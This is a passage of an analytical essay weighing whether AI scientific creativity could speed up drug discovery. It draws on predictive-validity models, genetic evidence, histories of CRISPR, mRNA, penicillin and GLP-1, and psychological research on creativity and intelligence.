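Testing ten times as many candidates improves the pick about as much as raising the test's correlation by 0.1. The highest test score rises very slowly as the number of candidates, N, grows, whereas the expected value of the pick rises in proportion to the correlation, ρ. The difference is extreme when the test is poor. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the expected value of the pick. A company that kept the original test would need to screen over ten billion candidates instead of 1,000 to get the same gain.

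Scannell and Bosley's full model calculates something slightly different, the share of selected candidates that would succeed. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is good enough, and a company takes forward only the top-scoring 1 in 1,000. At a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives a success rate of about 23%. Screening ten times as many candidates and taking only the top 1 in 10,000 raises this to 34%. Raising the correlation to 0.6 instead gives 35%, so the rule of thumb holds here.

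Over much of the range Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the test's correlation by 0.1 helps more than screening ten times as many candidates. The reverse is true when good candidates are extremely rare. If only 1 in 100,000 is good enough, the success rate starts at about 0.16%. Ten times more screening raises it to 0.44%, while the better correlation raises it to 0.29%. Scannell and Bosley note that screening matters more when successes are very rare and the test is already good.

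The model takes the pool of candidates as given, but an inventive scientist, human or artificial, might propose better candidates and not just more of them. In the simplified version, improving the average candidate by 0.31 standard deviations does as much good as testing ten times as many. But proposing better candidates itself requires better judgement, because the scientist needs a reason to expect them to do better, and that reason is useful only to the extent that it predicts results in patients.

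A new source of judgement also has to add information that the existing ones lack. Suppose two tests each correlate 0.5 with results in patients. The best combination of the two correlates 0.71 with those results if the tests are uncorrelated with each other, but only 0.53 if they correlate 0.8 with each other. So an AI that reasons brilliantly about the same mouse data everyone else uses may add little, while a mediocre measurement of something new in people could add a lot.

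### What human genetics adds

Genetic evidence is one such measurement. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a particular protein weaker or stronger. If they get a disease less often, a drug that changes the protein in the same way has a better chance of working against it.

Minikel and colleagues matched 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease against a catalogue of known links between genes and traits. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market as those without. The factor was 3.7 when the evidence came from inherited diseases caused by a single gene. In most areas of medicine the advantage appeared mainly in phases 2 and 3, as expected if genetics helps people choose targets that affect the disease. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found a more than twofold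 advantage where the responsible gene was clear. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (2024) found that trials that stopped early had less genetic support.

These comparisons are retrospective, and in most of the cases Minikel and colleagues studied, researchers discovered the genetic link after the drug programme had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that nobody yet knows how much a company would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets. King and colleagues did find that the advantage held for later successes, but only for the single-gene evidence.

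Even at face value, a 2.6-fold improvement is well short of tenfold. If programmes without genetic support succeed about 9% of the time, those with it would succeed about 23% of the time, and about three-quarters would still fail. A genetic link is also not enough to pick a target. Before 2020, large surveys had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes. Excluding drugs backed by stronger genetic evidence, only one of those genes was the target of a marketed drug.

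Still, companies have barely used this genetic evidence. Only 4.8% of active programmes have genetic support, and Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have tested in people only 1.1% of the gene-disease pairs that genetics supports. Many of the proteins involved are hard to reach with a drug, and much of the evidence is recent. But when genetics did prompt a programme, the first trial came on average 13 years after the genetic discovery.

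### Three ways to raise validity

One way to judge candidates better is to reason harder from facts that somebody already knows. The unused genetic evidence and the experience of the drug company AstraZeneca both suggest there is room for this. After reviewing its failures, AstraZeneca began checking whether each project had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and market. The company reported that the share of its chosen candidates that successfully completed phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Part of this improvement may have been luck. Scannell warns that companies attract attention after a good run and then tend to return to the average.

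Good judgement depends on accurate facts, and many published findings are wrong. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories can't reproduce 75 to 90% of preclinical results from high-profile journals. An AI that had read every paper would first have to work out which ones to believe. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that AI-designed drugs have so far done better than average in phase 1 trials but only about average in phase 2. This suggests that AI has improved the molecules more than the choice of what they should act on.

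New measurements can help where reasoning is not enough, and Scannell credits them with much of the rise in approvals since about 2012. Genetic tests let researchers identify the patients whose illness involves a particular mechanism, especially in rare diseases and certain subtypes of cancer. A laboratory model of that mechanism predicts much better for those patients than for a mixed group. Common diseases with many contributing genes have benefited far less.

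Researchers can also build better experimental models, which need not be modern. In the early 1970s, James Black's team developed drugs against stomach acid partly by testing them in live animals, which showed acid production, side effects and the drug's passage through the body all at once. Scannell told Lubroth that each round of testing was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but was "remarkably informative". The industry later switched to fast tests of how tightly a compound binds to one protein, and often found compounds that bound tightly but were useless as drugs. Researchers now hope to get better models from small pieces of human tissue that mimic organs. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* proposes combining these with computer models of patients.

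### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, thinks believers in superintelligence overlook all this measuring and testing. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he calls their mistake "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no mind could work out how the human body functions just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Like Miller, he points out that experiments on living things take time. Simulations don't avoid this problem, because they run faster than their subjects only by leaving things out, and someone has to check against reality whether the omissions matter.

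Kelly's argument works against the idea that superintelligence would produce a cure within days. It is much weaker against a tenfold speedup, and Kelly himself expects AI to accelerate discovery significantly. His point about simulations is also weaker than it looks. A drug company needs a somewhat better ranking of candidates than it has now, not a complete copy of the body. In Scannell and Bosley's model, raising predictive validity from 0.5 to 0.6 is already valuable. A simulation that leaves out nearly everything about the body can still achieve that, provided it keeps what matters for the ranking.

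### Javorsky on data, complexity and incentives

Emilia Javorsky also doubts that intelligence is the bottleneck. Her essay *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) makes a more medical case, with three main reasons.

She writes that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, and that the world has more brilliant scientists than it can fund. Yet drug approvals have stayed flat and cancer deaths have hardly changed. Five-year survival for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, was about 20% when he fell ill and is 21.9% now, 14 years later.

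This is the weakest part of her case. The 73-day figure comes from a projection published in 2011. Taken literally, it means that medical knowledge grows about thirtyfold every year, so it can't be a measure of anything like understanding. By Scannell's count, approvals have roughly doubled since 2010. The American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, although much of that is due to less smoking. And if scientists already produce more ideas than anyone can test, more ideas of the same quality would be of little use, but better judgement might still help.

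Her argument about the nature of biology is better. She says AI does well where the rules are complete or the data plentiful, and that biology has neither. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she adds that biology has no first principles to calculate from, and that computers covering the whole Earth could not simulate a week of one person's biology. Cancer has also looked more complicated the longer people have studied it. She agrees that specialised AI works very well where good data exist, as with mammograms or libraries of compounds of known toxicity.

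Complexity makes prediction harder, but people can sometimes predict what they can't explain. A cancer researcher commenting on *Cancer has a surprising amount of detail* points out that doctors used thalidomide and related drugs against blood cancers for years before anyone understood how they worked. If a program reads a tissue slide and its advice helps the patient live longer, the researcher would use it now and look for the mechanism later. Javorsky's point about data still holds, since such a program has to learn from many slides and from what happened to the patients they came from.

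Her remaining reason is that medicine's institutions give people the wrong incentives, and Scannell's account of laboratory models supports her. Cancer researchers told him they knew their models were poor. But if a company paid for a better model and used it to find a target, its rivals could copy the target as soon as early trial results came out, without paying for the model. Academics earn little credit for the dull work of checking whether a mouse responds to drugs as patients do. Specialists seldom admit that their models are bad, because they fear losing their programmes. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on models that, in Scannell's words, "nearly everyone involved believes to be inadequate".

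### How far invention can help

The obvious reply to Kelly and Javorsky is that inventing the missing measurements and models is itself creative scientific work. Physicists had to design the collider in Kelly's example before it could produce any data. Amodei's virtual biologist would spend much of its time on such inventions. If Scannell and Bosley are right that the supply of valid models may be the main constraint on drug research, a machine with great scientific creativity and no other talent would be working on the right problem.

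I think of this as a strong reply on data and a partial one on complexity. 

A new instrument can supply facts that researchers could not get from reading, but they need results from patients before they can trust a new model. They would have to compare laboratory and human results for several hundred drugs to reliably tell a model with a correlation of 0.5 from one with 0.6. Doctors have only about 1,000 approved drug molecules across all of medicine, and for an untreatable disease they have none that work. So the improvements that matter most are often too small to detect, and a brilliant inventor could produce a better model without being able to prove it is better.

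Some of the human data already exist. Scannell and Bosley recommend standard sets of drugs that researchers could use to compare models of each disease, and the thousands of candidates that failed in trials could serve the same purpose. Collecting other data requires new volunteers. The genetic evidence depends on cheap sequencing, a technical invention, but also on projects like UK Biobank, which persuaded half a million people to give blood and access to their medical records.

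Invention helps least with incentives. AI might make a better model cheaper to build, but rivals could still copy any drug target it revealed. Public funders could pay for models that no company can profit from, as they do for other shared scientific tools. Better judgement would also require companies to share their results on failed drugs, which they currently have little reason to do.

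## How past medical breakthroughs were found

Amodei bases his forecast of a tenfold speedup on how biology has advanced. He estimates that researchers make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or intervene in them, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR, genome sequencing, better microscopes and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that many more talented, creative researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the rate or more, and that most other progress in biology and medicine would follow.

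The forecast depends on that last assumption. If major discoveries drove half of progress and the other half continued at its old pace, ten times as many discoveries would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 5.5.

Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that talent is scarce:

- Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill more than luck.
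- Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Sometimes nobody made the connection, and sometimes other scientists failed to support a promising idea.
- Successful projects often began small, or as afterthoughts, so large budgets don't explain them.

There are good examples of the first reason. Ed Boyden helped to invent both optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, and expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that ordinary microscopes can show finer detail. But early success also brings money, equipment and good students, which make a second success more likely. The other two reasons depend on what delayed discoveries, which is easier to judge from individual cases.

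### From bacterial repeats to gene editing

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues at Osaka University were studying a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli* when they came across a short piece of DNA that repeated at regular intervals. Stretches of unrelated DNA, which biologists now call spacers, separated the repeats. Nobody knew what any of it did. A few years later Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Spain, found similar repeats in a microbe that lives in very salty water. He searched older papers by hand and found the Japanese one, according to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*. Because the two microbes are so distantly related, he suspected the repeats had an important function.

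Finding that function took another decade, largely because researchers first had to sequence the genomes of many bacteria and of the viruses that infect them. Much of that work took place during the Human Genome Project, as *The CRISPR tool kit for genome editing and beyond* recounts. In 2005 three groups, including Mojica's, linked the repeats to immunity because the spacers matched the DNA of viruses. *Advances in CRISPR/Cas9* describes their hypothesis that bacteria use these stored fragments to recognise the same viruses later. According to the geneticist Eric Lander's history, *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), several journals had turned down Mojica's paper.

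In 2007 scientists at Danisco, a company that makes yoghurt cultures, confirmed the idea by adding and removing spacers and watching the bacteria gain and lose resistance to a virus. A year later Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that the system attacks DNA, and suggested that it might be useful outside bacteria. Emmanuelle Charpentier's group found a missing part of the system in 2011, and in 2012 she and Jennifer Doudna turned it into a simple tool that scientists could aim at almost any DNA sequence. The first CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease, won approval in late 2023.

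So most of Amodei's 25-year gap was not spent waiting for someone to think of gene editing. In 1987, too few viral genomes had been sequenced to explain the spacers. As sequences accumulated in public databases, a very good reader might have matched spacers to viruses a few years before 2005. By 2008, people had suggested gene editing as a use, before anyone could build the tool.

### Sixty years of mRNA

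Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. If doctors could deliver the right mRNA, patients' own cells would make the protein that a treatment or vaccine needs. *Developing mRNA for therapy* (Karikó, 2025) traces the path from the molecule's discovery in 1961 to the first approved product 60 years later. By 1978 researchers had put mRNA into mammalian cells and got the cells to make the protein it encoded. In 1984 a new test-tube method let them make mRNA for any protein.

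By 1993 an mRNA flu vaccine had produced an immune response in mice. But most companies that had tried mRNA vaccines dropped them during the 1990s because stable preparations cost too much, according to *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines*. Synthetic mRNA also caused severe inflammation. Katalin Karikó, then at the University of Pennsylvania, kept working on mRNA. *The forerunners and successful partnerships behind the BioNTech mRNA vaccine* describes how she failed to win grants and moved between laboratories, depending on who would pay for her research. In 1997 she met the immunologist Drew Weissman by chance at a photocopier.

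Together they worked out why the body reacted so badly. *mRNA-based therapies* explains that they found synthetic and bacterial RNA set off immune cells, while mRNA from more complex organisms did not. Human RNA carries small chemical changes that help it escape this reaction. In 2005 they reported that replacing one building block of synthetic mRNA with a slightly altered version greatly reduced the inflammation.

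Altering the mRNA probably mattered a lot. In 2021 CureVac's first COVID-19 vaccine, which used unaltered mRNA, prevented only about 48% of cases, compared with the 95% that Moderna and Pfizer reported for theirs. New variants and a lower dose may explain part of the gap. The vaccines also needed tiny fatty particles to carry the mRNA into cells, which other teams had spent years developing.

Karikó's case is a strong example of neglected talent. A well-funded team could probably have run the decisive comparisons several years sooner. But missed connections and lack of support are evidence for different things, although Amodei treats them as evidence for the same thing. A cleverer scientist can make a connection that others missed, whereas Karikó already had a promising project and needed funders to recognise it.

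### Penicillin after the mouldy plate

In 1928 the London bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned from holiday and was about to throw out a mouldy plate of bacteria. He looked again and saw a clear ring around the mould where no bacteria were growing. The paper *Alexander Fleming* describes how unlikely this was. A cool spell gave the mould time to develop, and warmer days then brought the bacteria to a stage at which penicillin could destroy them.

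Fleming published his results in 1929 but could not purify penicillin, which was unstable. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) recounts that nobody turned it into a drug for a decade, although Fleming sent the mould to anyone who asked. Around 1930 Cecil Paine, a doctor in Sheffield, cured eye infections with a crude extract but never published the result. In 1932 a team of chemists extracted penicillin from the mould broth into ether, but lost it when they evaporated the ether. Interest in drugs against bacteria had waned by then, and revived only after the success of the sulfa drugs in the mid-1930s.

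In 1939 Howard Florey assembled a team at Oxford after his colleague Ernst Chain found Fleming's paper on penicillin. Norman Heatley worked out how to grow the mould in quantity and suggested moving the penicillin from ether back into water, which solved the chemists' earlier problem. The team then infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave four of them penicillin. By morning only the treated mice were alive. In February 1941 the first patient, a policeman covered in abscesses, improved within a day but died after the supply ran out.

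British companies were too busy with the war to mass-produce penicillin, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States. Government scientists in Peoria, Illinois, suggested feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making, which greatly increased production. A mouldy cantaloupe from a market supplied a strain that made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Drug companies then learned to grow the mould in deep, stirred tanks instead of shallow dishes, using the beer industry's knowledge of fermentation, according to *What's in a Name?*. The United States went from having too little penicillin to treat one patient in 1941 to having enough for the Allied forces by September 1943.

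A company in the occupied Netherlands repeated much of this work in secret. Gaynes says its scientists started in 1943 from Fleming's 1929 paper, tested 18 strains of mould, and later obtained a Swiss article with details of the Allied methods. They grew the mould in milk bottles and kept their German guard supplied with gin, so he slept most afternoons. Fleming's paper was therefore enough for a capable team to start from. The Dutch also had good reason in 1943 to think the effort would succeed, which chemists in 1932 had lacked.

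### Making a two-minute hormone last

GLP-1 is a gut hormone that makes the pancreas release insulin when blood sugar is high, and it also reduces appetite. Drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy), now treat diabetes and obesity.

The discovery of GLP-1 depended on gene cloning, then a new technique. In the early 1980s Joel Habener's laboratory in Boston decoded the anglerfish gene for glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. The mammalian version of the gene also encoded two unknown hormones. One of them, GLP-1, was identical in all four mammals examined, which suggested that it did something important. Drucker, Habener and Holst (2017) recall in *Discovery, characterization, and clinical development of the glucagon-like peptides* that the expected form of the hormone, 37 amino acids long, gave unclear results. Another possible cutting point in the sequence suggested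 a form six amino acids shorter, and experiments published in 1987 showed that this form strongly stimulated insulin release. The same year, Jens Juul Holst's group in Copenhagen found the short form by extracting the natural hormone from gut tissue.

By 1993 an infusion of the hormone GLP-1 had brought diabetic patients' blood sugar down to normal. But an enzyme destroyed half of the hormone within about two minutes, so simple injections barely worked. Pfizer supported an early attempt to make a drug from it, then ended the project because executives did not want a new diabetes treatment that patients had to inject. Daniel Drucker, who had studied the hormone in Habener's laboratory, told The New York Times that GLP-1 research was "a pretty lonely field".

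In the early 1990s John Eng, a researcher at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found a molecule in Gila monster venom that acts like GLP-1 but lasts for hours. It became exenatide, the first drug of this kind, which the FDA approved in 2005. *For Weight Loss* notes that nausea and vomiting nearly ended development of these drugs, until researchers began raising the dose gradually.

The Danish company Novo Nordisk started from the human hormone instead. Its chemists replaced the amino acids one by one to learn which were essential, as Knudsen and Lau (2019) describe in *The Discovery and Development of Liraglutide and Semaglutide*. The chemists then attached fatty acids so that the hormone would bind to albumin, a long-lived protein in the blood. If it bound too tightly, too little was free to act. After testing many fatty acid lengths and attachment points, they arrived at liraglutide,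 a daily injection, and later semaglutide, a weekly one.

Proving that GLP-1 drugs were useful and safe took much longer than first observing their effect on appetite. Novo Nordisk and its academic partners patented that effect in 1996, and the main obesity trials of liraglutide later included about 4,000 people and lasted up to three years, according to *Reflections on the discovery GLP-1 as a satiety hormone*. After a safety scare over another diabetes drug, the FDA also required heart-safety trials for new diabetes medicines. Timmerman Report's *The Tao of Drucker* (2024) argues that GLP-1 drugs suited large companies because few others had the time, money and range of expertise to bring them to market.

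### A discovery made in the library

Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago with no medical training, came much closer to making a medical discovery by thought alone. In 1986 he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold.

*EpiphaNet* sets out Swanson's reasoning. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson brought together 25 articles on fish oil and 34 on Raynaud's and found that the two groups were not connected by citations. Anyone who had read both could have concluded that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, but apparently nobody had published the idea. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call such pairs of literatures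 complementary. Swanson later found a link between magnesium and migraine in the same way.

A small trial gave the idea some support. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's alone, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. The doctors may have had the idea independently, since they already knew that fish oil affected blood vessels. Fish oil has not become a standard treatment.

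Generating such links is also easier than choosing among them. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that searched for undiscovered connections to Raynaud's. When it ranked them by the number of intermediate links, fish oil came 1,025th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* reports a later method that moved fish oil up, but only to 45th at best.

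### Counting how drugs began

In 2011, David Swinney and Jason Anthony examined how drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008 were discovered. Fifty were small molecules that worked in a new way. Scientists found 28 of these by phenotypic screening, which means testing substances for a useful effect in cells or animals without first choosing a target for them to act on. Only 17 came from choosing a target first. Among drugs that used an existing mechanism, more came from starting with a target than from phenotypic screening.

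Jörg Eder and two colleagues at Novartis reached nearly the opposite result in 2014. They counted 113 drugs with new mechanisms approved from 1999 to 2013 and attributed 78 to research that started from a chosen target and only eight to phenotypic screening. They covered a longer period than Swinney and Anthony, which gave newer target-based projects time to reach the market. Their 78 also included 33 biologics, such as antibodies, which Swinney and Anthony had put in a separate group. And they defined phenotypic screening more narrowly, leaving out 25 drugs that began with a compound whose effects scientists already knew. In 2023 Arash Sadri found that target-based tests had produced only 9.4% of all approved small-molecule drugs, including much older ones.

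The counts disagree too much to settle which method is better, but they show that scientists have often found an effective drug before they could explain how it worked. An AI that explained disease well would therefore speed up only some of the search unless it could also design and run many experiments.

### Chance and simultaneous discovery

Chance played a part in several of these cases. Fleming's plate was contaminated by accident, and Karikó met Weissman at a photocopier. An AI that only read papers would have missed both. In McCarty's essay, the biologist Sam Rodriques describes a project that failed for six months because a rubber gasket was leaking a chemical. He thinks laboratories will need people until robots can notice things like an unexpected oily film in a dish. Fleming also needed experience to make use of his luck. He had already discovered another antibacterial substance,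 lysozyme, in a similar way, so he knew what a clear patch might mean.

Most of the discoveries also needed an earlier technique. CRISPR depended on sequencing, GLP-1 on gene cloning, and mRNA medicines on a way to make mRNA in a test tube. This limits how many discoveries can happen in parallel, as Amodei accepts. He quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought scientific progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". Creative people invent techniques too, so this is more a reason not to expect every discovery at once than a reason to doubt what creativity can do.

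Simultaneous discovery more directly challenges the idea that talent is scarce, because it shows that if one team had been missing, the discovery would have come only a little later. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently at about the same time. Three groups linked CRISPR to immunity in 2005, a Lithuanian team reached much the same result as Charpentier and Doudna in 2012, and teams in Boston and Copenhagen both found active GLP-1 in 1987.

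A simple model shows how much time extra researchers could have saved. Suppose a discovery has just become possible, and each of n researchers has the same small chance, λ, of making it in any year. The average wait for the first discovery is 1/(nλ) years, and the average gap before another researcher makes it is 1/((n − 1)λ) years, which is nearly the same when n is large. So if two teams succeed within months of each other, the discovery had probably not been possible for long. In that case, ten times as many researchers would have saved little time.

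The same reasoning supports Amodei's view in cases where nobody else was close to the same discovery. No rival team purified penicillin in the 1930s, and Karikó and Weissman had little competition in making mRNA less inflammatory. More able people might have saved years in both cases.

His third reason, that great discoveries often start as neglected projects, is hard to assess from successes alone. Karikó's persistence looks wise because she was right, but histories of medicine rarely mention people who spent 20 years on a neglected idea that failed. To know whether funders reject too many good projects, someone would have to follow the rejected ones and count how many worked.

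### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues studied the productivity of whole research fields. They divided research output by effort, measured as spending adjusted for researchers' wages. For new drugs in the United States, output per unit of effort fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014. In cancer research, each published clinical trial was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one year by 2006.

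If the decline in drug research continues as drugs accumulate, a tenfold speedup would require much more than ten times the effort. Keeping output steady would take twice as much effort every 20 years, so the next 50 years of new drugs would need

∫₀⁵⁰ 2^(t/20) dt ≈ 134

years of work at today's level. Doing that in 5 years would take about 27 times today's effort.

Millions of AI researchers might supply that much thinking, but drug companies spend much of their research money on trials. The figures also don't prove that good ideas have become rarer. Scannell argues that research has moved on to diseases with poor laboratory models, which would cause the same decline. If so, one new method that predicted results in patients could reverse part of the decline.

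### Where better ideas would have saved time

The histories allow rough estimates of how much time a more inventive scientist could have saved:

| Breakthrough | Time that better ideas might have saved | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|
| CRISPR gene editing | A few of the 25 years | Genome sequences and years of experiments |
| mRNA vaccines | Several years before 2005 | Funding for an unpopular project, better packaging and trials |
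| Penicillin | Much of the decade after 1929 | Willingness to try again, and mass production |
| GLP-1 drugs | A few years after 1987 | Companies willing to sell injections, and long trials |
| Fish oil for Raynaud's | Most of the wait for the hypothesis | A small trial |

Hindsight makes missed ideas look more obvious than they were, so the real savings might have been smaller. Only the fish-oil hypothesis needed little more than reading and thought, and it was by far the least important of the five.

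Researchers found promising leads for penicillin, mRNA and GLP-1 years before most institutions took them seriously. An AI with great scientific creativity could have helped by solving the technical problems that made each lead look hopeless, as Heatley did for penicillin. Strong results can also persuade people when arguments don't. Growing mould on a large scale was much easier to justify after the mouse experiment. But someone still had to pay for the first experiments, and Florey had to travel to America to persuade its government and drug companies to make penicillin.

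## Whether scientific creativity can be separated from general intelligence

An AI with great scientific creativity and no other talent could have sped up several medical breakthroughs, if such an AI is possible. The people who make discoveries can also hold a conversation, plan a week and guess what a colleague wants. They might have made the same discoveries without those abilities, or scientific creativity might depend on nearly everything else a mind can do. For decades, psychologists have studied how creativity and intelligence are related in people, but their results are hard to apply to machines.

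### Combining ideas, exploring rules and changing them

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thinks new ideas arise through combination, exploration or transformation (*Computer Models of Creativity*, 2009).

- Combination joins familiar ideas that nobody had joined before. One of her examples is William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump.
- Exploration searches the possibilities that an accepted set of rules allows. Novo Nordisk's chemists did this when they tried one variant of GLP-1 after another.
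- Transformation changes or drops one of the rules, which makes new ideas possible. Biologists used to assume that anything infectious must carry genes. In 1982 Stanley Prusiner proposed that a misfolded protein, which he called a prion, could spread brain disease without any.

The boundary between exploration and transformation is fuzzy, because even a trivial change to the rules allows something new. Boden thinks exploration makes up the vast majority of what even very original scientists do.

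Combination provides the strongest argument that creativity needs broad knowledge, even though transformation sounds more demanding. Boden considers combination the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for computers. A program can easily join ideas at random, but producing combinations that are mostly worth having takes a rich store of knowledge about the world. Harvey's comparison of the heart to a pump is useful only to someone who knows what pumps do and which differences between the two don't matter. The program that ranked fish oil 1,025th among possible links to Raynaud's made connections easily but was poor at identifying the interesting ones.

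Exploration needs the least breadth, because a program can search within a set of rules if someone can state them precisely. Boden reports that such programs have matched skilled professionals in several fields. The BACON programs, begun in the 1970s, derived Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the same data that scientists had used centuries earlier. But the programmers had told BACON to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Boden points out that the scientists' greater achievement was arguably asking whether mathematics could describe such events at all.

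It is harder to say whether transformation requires general intelligence. A program can change its own rules at random and keep the changes that work without understanding them. Researchers at the University of Sussex used this method to try to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a regular signal, and got a crude radio receiver that picked up waves from a nearby computer monitor. The program had no general intelligence and still produced something its makers had not imagined, but people had to work out what it was.

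Ideas that break the accepted rules are also hard to judge, because people tend to judge them by those rules. Boden's medical example is Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands.

Boden wrote long before today's language models, when no AI system had anything like an ordinary adult's stock of concepts. Language models have since acquired a very large stock by training on text about nearly everything. AI developers therefore achieved the ability she considered hardest through very general training. An AI meant to connect distant parts of medicine would probably benefit from knowing a lot outside medicine, as Harvey did from knowing about pumps.

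### Having ideas and choosing among them

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought consists of "blind variation and selective retention". In Gabora's (2013) summary, the creator alters an idea in many ways, selects the best versions, and repeats this until one is good enough. "Blind" means the creator doesn't know in advance which versions will work, though the versions need not be random.

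Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist most closely associated with the theory today, has made it more exact. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by three quantities:

- p, the initial probability that the thinker comes up with it
- u, how useful it turns out to be
- v, how much the thinker already knows about its usefulness

Creativity is then the product of originality, usefulness and surprise, as he explains in a talk summarised in the Fetzer Franklin Fund's *scientific creativity discovery and invention as combinatorial*. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1, the formula is

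c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Suppose a chemist improves a drug with a change that nearly any chemist would have tried and expected to work. With p and v both at 0.9 and u at 1, the idea scores 0.01. An equally useful idea that was unlikely to occur to anyone, and that nobody had reason to trust, might have p and v both at 0.1 and score 0.81. A useless idea scores zero, however original it is.

The last factor, 1 − v, means that an idea isn't creative at all if the thinker is certain it will work, because the thinker is then only applying knowledge. The most creative ideas are those whose value nobody can know without testing them, so creativity always involves some trial and error. By this definition, a more creative AI would not necessarily be better at predicting which of its ideas would succeed.

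Generating variations takes little intelligence, since a simple program can list molecules. Selecting among them takes judgement, and how broad that judgement must be depends on the ways an idea could fail. Scannell and Bosley used a model of drug discovery to show that medicine needs predictions of which candidates will work.

Predicting whether a molecule will stick to its target is a narrow problem in chemistry, and predicting whether it will damage the liver takes wider knowledge of biology. Whether diabetics will accept another injection is hardly a scientific question. An AI expert only in science could answer the first two questions and leave the third to people, but people with ordinary social understanding won't always answer it correctly. Pfizer's executives got it wrong when they dropped GLP-1, believing that diabetics would not accept another injection.

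### What tests of people show

Psychologists often measure creative potential with tests of divergent thinking, in which people give many answers to an open question, such as what to do with a brick. They then correlate the scores with intelligence. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common.

In 2005 the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of only 0.17 between intelligence and divergent thinking, meaning they shared about 3% of their variation. Gerwig and colleagues' *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (2021) updated her work with 112 studies of 34,610 people. The correlation rose to 0.25, or about 6% shared variation, apparently because the new analysis corrected for unreliable tests.

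The correlation also depends on how researchers run the test. It reached 0.31 to 0.37 when they used exam-like conditions, told people to be creative and scored the originality of the answers. They found no clear correlation when they presented the test as a game. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, report a correlation of about 0.40 in studies that use statistical models to remove more of the measurement error.

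Listing uses for a brick, a task in some creativity tests, is very different from inventing a drug. Wai and Brown cite a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and real creative achievement overall, and 0.19 for achievement in science. A correlation of 0.19 leaves about 96% of the variation in scientific achievement unexplained. Both correlations are probably too low, because most of the studies relied on one questionnaire in which people report their own achievements, and because measurement errors weaken correlations.

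### Whether intelligence stops mattering above some level

According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creativity only up to a certain level, usually put at an IQ of 120. If this were true, great scientists would need to be fairly intelligent, but being even more intelligent would not make them more creative.

Kim found nearly the same correlation between IQ and creativity below an IQ of 120 (0.24) as above it (0.20). Researchers in Austria later tested 297 people and used a statistical method to find the threshold instead of assuming one. The threshold was an IQ of about 85 for the number of ideas people produced, about 100 for producing two original ideas, and 120 for a more demanding standard of originality. They found no threshold for creative achievement, so higher intelligence continued to help.

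Other studies disagree about whether a threshold exists even for scores on creativity tests. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, a study of Chinese children, found one. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* analysed two datasets in three ways and found no compelling evidence of one.

Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, studied a much larger sample of 9,358 students in an enrichment programme in Hong Kong. They found a change at an IQ of about 102, but not at 120. Above 102, each extra IQ point went with about a quarter as many extra ideas as below it. They counted ideas without scoring their quality, so their result applies to fluency more than to creativity.

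In *Is creativity without intelligence possible?* (2016), Karwowski, Dul and colleagues report eight studies with 12,255 participants. They found that intelligence was necessary for creativity but not sufficient. Many intelligent people produced few creative ideas, but highly creative people with low intelligence were rare.

### Mathematically gifted children as adults

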